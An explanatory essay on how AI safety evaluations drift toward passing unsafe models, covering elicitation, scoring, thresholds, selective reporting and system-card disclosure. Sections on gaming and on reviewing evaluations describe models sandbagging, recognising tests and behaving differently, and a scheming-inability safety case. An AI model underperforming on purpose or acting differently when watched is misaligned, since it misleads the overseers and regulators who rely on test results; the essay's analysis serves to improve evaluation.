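# Detecting AI safety evaluations optimized to pass review rather than to find problems

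## What it means for a safety evaluation to be built to pass

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, used to judge the risk of using or releasing the model. Developers run these tests on new models before release and publish the results. Regulators, customers, insurers and company boards then base decisions on those results, usually without having tested the model themselves. An evaluation is built to pass if, because of how it was designed or reported, a dangerous model would probably also have gotten an acceptable result. Such an evaluation helps these decision-makers very little, even if every detail in it is honest and nobody intended it to be built to pass.

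### What the evidence consists of

Many safety evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers put to every model in the same way. A tester might send a model 500 harmful requests and count how often it complies. The harm rate is the share of trials that produce the harmful behavior, and a clean result is one in which the test finds no instance of the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that the harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers prompt it, how they score its answers, what threat they have in mind and how they sample trials. Changing any of these can change the harm rate even when the model stays the same.

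Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harm. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. It also warns that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the team had little access or few resources.

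Benchmark results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, for example with tools, repeated attempts or extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software, on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then tested the same model with a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. The model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound.

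The developer reports all this in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics including weapons, hacking and honesty. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself but also brought in outside testers, whose findings informed the decision to launch.

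The results usually determine whether a model has reached a threshold, the point at which a developer's own policy or a rule calls for more safeguards or for no release. In the policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta rules out releasing a model that reaches its "high" risk level, and OpenAI halts further development at its "critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large increase in its capabilities. A company can therefore benefit greatly from a result that doesn't reach the threshold.

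Which side a result falls on is often a matter of judgment. In the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports a test of how well the model, with its safeguards removed, could run a political influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores had bunched too close to the top to distinguish between models) and the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed them, but the classification still depended on its interpretation and not on the score alone.

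A third-party audit is an outside body's examination of a developer's safety claims, systems or practices. It uses some non-public information, unlike the testing that anyone can do through a public product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide the work into verification, or confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation, or measuring or analyzing the system and the organization behind it. They expect users, investors, insurers and policymakers to rely on the conclusions. An insurer could offer better terms to a business that builds on an audited model. Some governments rely on the same evidence. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law on the most advanced models leaves it to companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and empowers public bodies to verify it.

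### How likely would an unsafe model have been to get this result?

A safety evaluation is built to pass if an unsafe model would very probably have passed it too, which makes a good result close to worthless as evidence. Company statements about testing tend to be lists of activities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company had put the model through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Readers can learn from this list that tests took place, but not whether an unsafe model would have failed them.

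Suppose that 90% of unsafe models and 99% of safe ones pass a certain evaluation. If 1,000 of each are tested, 900 unsafe models and 990 safe ones will pass. Someone who knows only that one of these models passed should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 48%, down from 50% before the test.

If only 10% of the unsafe models pass a stricter evaluation, while the safe ones pass as often as before, there are 100 unsafe passes and 990 safe ones. The odds that a passing model is unsafe fall to about 9 to 91. The published result might be "the model passed" in both cases.

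The two evaluations differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. For a pass, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, on the lenient evaluation and 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10, on the strict one. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged.

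| Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of "unsafe" after a pass, if 50% before | Chance of "unsafe" after a pass, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 48% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 50% | 10% |

The bottom row shows that a hard evaluation isn't necessarily a good one. Nine models in ten fail, safe and unsafe alike, so a pass carries no information about safety. Kaur makes the same point about red teams. If a red team gets harmful output from unsafe models 90% of the time and from safe ones 10% of the time, its failure to get any is substantial evidence that a model is safe. If it gets harmful output 90% of the time from both, perhaps because it counts trivial rule-breaking as harm, a single failure is no evidence of safety. A high success rate for the attackers therefore doesn't prove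 that a test is good. Unsafe models must be much less likely to pass it than safe ones.

Only 1% of safe models fail the lenient evaluation in the top row, compared with 10% of unsafe ones. A failure is therefore ten times as likely from an unsafe model, and would move even odds that a model is unsafe to about 91 to 9. Failures on such a test are rare, but they can be strong evidence that a model is unsafe. A pass is only weak evidence of safety, and system cards mostly report passes. An acceptable result for an unsafe model is called a false pass. "Unsafe" here always means unsafe in the respect tested, so a model can truly pass a test on chemical weapons and still be dangerous at hacking.

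In practice, nobody has a thousand unsafe models to test, so the two probabilities are estimates at best. Barrett and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Much of that argument rested on tests in which the model had done badly at stealth. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacks such stealth in real use.

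Barrett and colleagues declined to put numbers on any of this because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them look at it from several sides, but that its outputs were not directly useful. This seems to be what a reviewer can expect from the likelihood ratio, which will seldom yield a trustworthy number but does show which facts are missing.

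### Fraud, drift and gaming by the model

An unsafe model can get a good result in three quite different ways, and people who argue about safety testing often run them together.

Fraud, hopefully the rarest case, means knowingly presenting a misleading result as sound, for example by inventing figures, leaving out runs that went badly, or testing a different model from the one on sale. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, counts as fraud when the testers cause it, for instance by holding back on elicitation so that a dangerous ability will not show.

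Drift does not require bad intent. A team may drop the slow tests because it is short of time, reuse last year's questions out of habit, or read an ambiguous answer as safe because it hopes the model is fine. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. They also point to groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. The problem can also begin before testing, when developers choose which harms a benchmark will cover. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, observes that even a skilled attacker who works within that set will not find a harm missing from it. Gaikwad found that a current model responded to prompts in other languages with harmful behavior that the usual English benchmarks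 had missed. Testers can miss such behavior simply because they work in English.

A model can also game an evaluation, even though the people involved may be honest and careful. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are probably being tested, and behave differently as a result. A model can also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might recognize a test of its hacking skills and sandbag so that its developer settles for security measures that are too weak. The testing organization Apollo Research noticed so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

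### Judging the design and leaving the motive aside

When a result looks suspicious, a reviewer does better for most purposes to put off asking whether the designers intended to mislead or were just careless. Motive isn't part of the likelihood ratio, so if 90% of unsafe models would pass, a pass is weak evidence of safety either way. Motives are also hard to establish from outside, whereas a developer can disclose the number of trials, the scoring rule and the amount of elicitation, and a reviewer can check them. And people who would rightly resent being accused of dishonesty can still fix a faulty design.

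Motive does matter in one case, fraud, because a reviewer who judges a design from its description assumes that the testers did what it says. Checking that assumption takes access to records, systems and staff, however closely the reviewer reads the description. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, then, a reviewer can usually say only how much the result is worth if the company did what it reports.

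Passing a lenient test doesn't show that a model is unsafe, because nearly all safe models pass lenient tests too. A reader who put the chance of serious danger at 10% before the test should lower it only slightly after a lenient pass, to 9.2% (see the table above). The choice of an easy test may itself be a bad sign, since a developer with something to hide would be more inclined to choose one, but it is probably weak evidence while haste and habit lead companies with nothing to hide to use easy tests too. A pass on a test that was built to pass therefore leaves open whether the model is safe. This doesn't discredit safety tests in general, since a clean result can be strong evidence about harms that are common enough to show up in the number of trials the testers ran.

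The matter is urgent in December 2026 because outside audits are about to become routine before there is agreement on what makes a good one. Six companies have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large developers from January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

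A reviewer can begin with the published document alone. Knowing the usual ways an evaluation drifts toward a pass, the reviewer can ask whether this one could have failed and which result would have stopped the release. The reviewer can also check for pre-registration, which means filing a dated test plan and the rule for reading its results before anyone sees them. The number of trials then helps show how much a clean result proves. Other checks need access to models or data. The reviewer can run the evaluation on a positive control, a model known to have the problem, to see whether the evaluation detects it. A backcheck independently repeats a random sample of an auditor's measurements, and the reviewer can also search for traces of gaming. The remaining checks cover who chose and paid the auditors, what the developer let them see and publish, and whether anyone inspects their work.

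## How an evaluation drifts toward a pass

The designers of a safety evaluation make a series of choices, from which risks to test for to which results to publish. Nearly every choice has a legitimate option that saves time or money and also makes a pass more likely. If the designers take that option several times, they can end up with an evaluation built to pass, whether or not they intended it.

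### Which risks to test for

Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of an outside assessment when the assessors work with non-public information. A developer could use that influence to steer testers away from an area where it expects the model to do badly.

More often, probably, a risk goes untested because a good test is difficult or expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a case in which Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular security benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. If a system card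 leaves out this kind of test, the reason may just be the price. The omission is more suspicious if the developer tested earlier models for the same risk and then stopped without explanation.

### Which version of the model, and how hard to push it

Outside testers often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ends. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, warns that such a checkpoint could differ meaningfully from the released model. For instance, METR, an independent evaluator, tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Testing early makes sense because findings that arrive after release can't affect the decision to release. An early checkpoint may look more dangerous than the final model because it lacks safeguards, or less dangerous because it lacks abilities. The choice of checkpoint is suspicious when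 a developer has several versions and sends testers the one it expects to do best.

Academic research has a related problem, which is that papers often evaluate models weaker than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a scholarly database and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Where they could, they compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many ability benchmarks. The median paper's models trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* does not allege bad faith, and it mentions slow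 publication and lack of access to newer models as possible causes.

Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but the same audit found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on them disclosed whether reasoning was on. That setting is part of elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a test of dangerous abilities more likely to end in a pass, as happened in GPT-4 Turbo's first try at the buffer overflows.

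Thorough elicitation takes computing power and staff time, and outside testers may be unable to do it even if they want to. Axios reports that they often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. A reviewer might become suspicious if a developer gave the model tools and many attempts on the coding benchmarks in its marketing, but a single attempt without tools on the dangerous tasks.

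### Which benchmark to use

Testers tend to choose established benchmarks, partly because they can then compare the scores with those of earlier models. But a benchmark described as a measure of safety or alignment may mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this in 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single ability score, using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which the models differ most. The ability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

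Two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench (a set of 80 conversational questions) and Chatbot Arena (a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers), measured alignment with human preferences. Their correlations with ability were 78.7% and 62.1%, respectively. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment benchmarks tracked ability about as closely as another ability test would.

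Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. A company could do this without saying anything false, by training a larger model and reporting that its alignment score went up. A dangerous but very capable model would also score well, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio near 1.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because more capable models are less likely to cause accidents and part of the improvement in safety can be real. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure what people like in a chatbot's answers, which differs from testing for hacking or deception, but a reviewer can apply the same method to any benchmark with scores from enough models.

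### How the model answers and who marks the answers

Once testers have a set of questions, they still have to decide what form the answers should take and how to mark them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (March 2026, revised October 2026), Gringras measured how much these decisions matter. The main experiment followed a preregistered plan, with some later changes. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

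Two of the scaffolds changed the combined safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce breaks a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. Part of the drop occurred because three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice and the splitting step usually removed the answer options. In a follow-up with five models, Gringras put the options back. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The combined score also hid large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

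Gringras then ran a smaller experiment on answer format alone, with five models and 4,400 responses. The models answered the same 220 questions with and without a list of options. Higher scores are better in every row, and the differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
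| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open-ended format than in multiple choice, but general knowledge scores were lower, so neither format is always more lenient. The choice of format can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models at resisting sycophancy in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in the open-ended format. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scorer.

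Changing only the scorer can also overturn a conclusion. For the refusal benchmark, Gringras compared a language model acting as judge with a simple program that looked for typical refusal phrases. On 11,622 responses, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the keyword program would have changed four of the study's five exploratory findings. On one measure, DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 14.2 points under the keyword program but rose by 3.6 under the judge. Gringras counts a second finding as reversed, though in that case a fall of 28.6 points disappeared rather than becoming a rise.

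An earlier version of the paper used the keyword program, contrary to the registered plan, and Gringras later corrected this. Drift can therefore happen even to a researcher with no model to sell. Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and are marked consistently, and a keyword program is fast and easy to rerun. A less honest tester could try several formats and scorers and report the most flattering combination. Gringras shows how much opportunity there is to do this, but doesn't show that any developer has done it.

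One weakness of the study is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered the score by 5.6 points when Opus was excluded. Another is that the benchmarks cover only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, so the results don't show whether tests of weapons knowledge or deception are equally sensitive.

### Where to set the threshold and when to stop

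Suppose a model gives harmful output on 3% of prompts in the long run, which is too high to be safe. The testers give it 200 prompts, and it passes if at most 4 of the outputs are harmful. On average it will produce 6 harmful outputs, but the number varies by chance, and about 28% of the time it will be 4 or fewer. If the testers allow 6 instead of 4, the same model passes about 61% of the time.

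A strict limit also fails more acceptable models. With a limit of 2, the 3% model would pass only about 6% of the time, but a model with an acceptable harm rate of 1% would fail about a third of the time. With a limit of 4, the 1% model would fail only 5% of the time. So a developer can have a decent reason to choose a lenient limit. Moving the limit after seeing the results is much harder to defend, and pre-registration would expose it.

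Deciding when to stop testing can have a similar effect. Testers might check the results after 100 prompts and declare a pass if at most 2 outputs were harmful. Otherwise, they would continue to 200 prompts and apply the usual limit of 4. Both limits are 2%, but the 3% model now passes about 47% of the time because it gets two chances. Someone who just wanted to save money on a test that was going well could easily adopt this rule without noticing the problem.

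### How long testers get

The release date often determines when testing stops. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the same report, adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

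The published testing periods don't show a steady decline, however. miclchen compiled them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR had 7 days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but spent three weeks on GPT-5 that summer. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 over 8 days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic-risk evaluations. Many models have no published testing period, so these cases may not be typical.

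Apollo Research also received Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release, but decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. This was probably wise, since if a tester runs out of time and reports finding nothing, the report looks like a clean result.

Competition gives developers an ordinary commercial reason to hurry, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. Short deadlines would also suit a developer that preferred not to find problems. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily.

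Earlier access would ease the pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Another reason to start early, according to Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, is that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

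### Which runs to report

Suppose the developer of the same model, which has a 3% harm rate, makes five independent runs of 200 prompts and reports only the best one. Each run has a 72% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.72⁵, or about 19%. The developer can report a pass the other 81% of the time. Everything the developer says about the reported run could be true, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other four.

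The table compares this rule with other rules for passing. In it, the 3% model counts as unsafe and a model with a 1% harm rate counts as safe.

| Rule for a pass | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4 harmful outputs in 200 | 28% | 95% | 0.30 |
| At most 2 in the first 100, or else at most 4 in 200 | 47% | 97% | 0.49 |
| At most 6 in 200 | 61% | over 99% | 0.61 |
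| Best of five runs, at most 4 in 200 | 81% | over 99% | 0.81 |
| All five runs together, at most 20 in 1,000 | 3% | over 99% | 0.03 |

The last two rows use the same 1,000 responses. A developer that counts all of them has strong evidence of safety if the model passes, but one that reports only the best run has almost none.

There can be good reasons to leave results out. In the main scaffolding experiment, Gringras excluded 2,696 of 62,808 responses, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, omits the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic disclosed the omission and explained that it did not trust the model's behavior in these scenarios to be representative, because the model had often said that it recognized them as tests. When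 a developer says nothing, outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether it softened or withheld negative findings, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

Chatbot Arena is a real example of choosing among results, although it measures popularity, not safety. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A gap of this size is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that could keep the higher score would still climb the rankings. Two different versions of a larger model scored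 1059 and 1097, and part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard. They also accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Developers often have to choose between several candidate versions, and they may want to keep an unreleased model anonymous. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the site's problems may have emerged gradually, as design choices and concessions to large companies accumulated.

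### Training that comes to resemble the test

If training data closely resemble a test, a model can get much better at the test without improving much at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different shares of Chatbot Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that draws on the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited.

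An evaluation can drift toward a pass even when the developer acts sensibly. Suppose testers find that a model helps with a certain kind of fraud, and the developer then trains it to refuse similar requests. A better score on the same test afterwards is only weak evidence about how the model handles other kinds of fraud. A developer that wanted a quick pass could exploit this by training the model on imitations of the test questions.

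Researchers can also leak a test by using it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies, which found that within a year researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models they were testing. Those samples could end up in later training data if a company trains on its users' conversations. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Such scores could also mean that the benchmark has become too easy for the models, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

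In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists "Risks of contamination or 'Goodharting'" as a topic under its monitoring of training. Contamination means test material is in the training data. Goodharting means optimizing for a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Disclosures about either are most useful to a reviewer when they identify the affected tests and describe the training that resembled them.

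Gringras suggests that models may learn to behave safely mainly in the setting that standard benchmarks use, a direct question with a fixed answer format. This would help explain why scores change when the setting does, but it is a hypothesis because Gringras did not see the models' training data. If it is right, a developer could train a model to do well on a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's questions.

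## Ask whether the evaluation could have failed

A reader who has only the system card can't rerun the tests, but can often work out whether the developer would have recognized a bad result. It helps to ask five questions in order. What claim does the result support? What result would have refuted it? How strong was the elicitation? What did the testers compare the model with? What did they leave out?

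### The claim and what would have refuted it

Developers usually test something narrower than what they want to know. A benchmark may measure how well a model answers virology questions, while the decision to release it depends on whether it would help somebody make a weapon. A good system card connects the two by describing the attacker, the obstacle that stops the attacker now, and why the test shows whether the model would help overcome that obstacle. If the developer concludes from a score alone that the risk is low, the test may have little to do with the risk.

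In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a reader can give a system card a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

One criterion is about falsification. For half a point, a developer must state what test results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. If it concluded a model was below a risk threshold, it must describe the results that would have put the model above it. For the full point, it must also state whether it pre-registered this interpretation.

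McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for an imaginary model. Its developer would have moved it to a higher risk tier if it had met at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks or having its safeguards bypassed by a red team at least 40% of the time. Anyone with the results can check a rule like this. It is a bad sign when a developer fills a model card with thresholds but never explains what happens when the model crosses them.

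Under the standard, a developer should also state, for each test, which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In another sample, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and the real task is harder than the test. A higher score only means that more testing is needed. An easy test can be useful in this way because a model with the dangerous ability would be unlikely to do badly on it unless it was sandbagging or the elicitation was poor.

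### Elicitation, comparisons and omissions

A good account of elicitation is much more useful than a general assurance that the testers tried hard. It includes the exact model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the compute limits and the active safeguards. It also includes results under other conditions, because a score that jumped when testers added a tool might well rise again with more work.

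Readers can sometimes roughly check elicitation by comparing a developer's score with what others got from the same model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, did this with part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Anthropic had reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already gotten 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why METR's score was so much higher, by many times the difference between Anthropic's two models. The number of attempts allowed also affects scores. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

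The most informative comparison is usually with human experts. The developer should disclose how many took part, what they knew, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

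Comparisons with earlier models take less work, but they can hide real progress or suggest progress that didn't happen. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported 59% on a virology test for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question. When the test's makers later required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. The makers published their recommended format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

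The opposite mistake is to treat "no worse than the last model" as "safe". McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet, in which each model looks acceptable beside its predecessor while the absolute level of danger keeps rising. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. That comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the two, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

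The easiest way to find omissions is to compare a card with the previous one. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. According to Stein-Perlman, the Claude 4 card reported that Anthropic's models were below the benchmark's threshold and did not repeat the warning. A more careful developer lists the tests it dropped and explains why. Under STREAM, it should also disclose any notable disagreements over the results and how long its staff had to consider the results before release. A dated list of changes is also a good sign. OpenAI (2026) keeps one in the GPT-6 Astra card, and its September entry says that OpenAI updated some alignment evaluations and added the new results.

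### How developers have done so far

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three cards dated from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and those for tests marked by a program.

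| System card | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card had a test that met the criterion fully or partly, and for eight of these a test met it fully. Developers could therefore improve their cards a good deal by copying one another. But no card even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating concretely what would have falsified the conclusion.

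These scores measure only disclosure. A developer could get full marks for a terrible test by describing it honestly, and a low score doesn't mean the test was bad. Reed and colleagues also had to use judgment in scoring, although two of them scored most of the tests independently and the team let the companies object.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 release, so the earlier scores may be out of date. Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed. The closest recent exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades whole companies. Seven experts worked from public documents and companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The Institute praised Anthropic's elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, but told it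 to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Without such thresholds, an outsider can't easily tell which result would have changed the company's conclusion.

Stein-Perlman had made a harsher criticism in June 2025, based on the same generation of models, that the companies' results often looked worrying and the companies mostly did not explain why those results indicated safety.

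OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Of the four tests it reported for o3, the model scored close to the maximum on one and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that o3 was still below the threshold, or what would have put it over.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help users through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It shared results from six multiple-choice tests. A reader couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it was stronger than one.

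In Anthropic's case, the clearest example is its hacking evaluation. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but didn't give the scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three. Anthropic nevertheless said it had ruled out dangerous abilities.

Stein-Perlman doesn't show that any of these conclusions was false, and a company can explain a correct conclusion badly. But a reader who can't see why an expert-level score is reassuring can't estimate how likely an unsafe model would have been to get the same verdict.

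### What developers can say in reply

Publishing an account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do it, and developers may also regard their elicitation methods as commercially valuable. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement about them in the card. Reed and colleagues add that a sample question can still be informative with the name of the pathogen blacked out.

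This is a good reason to withhold test questions and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), but it seems a much weaker reason to withhold thresholds. An attacker gains very little from learning that a developer would have worried about a score above 60%.

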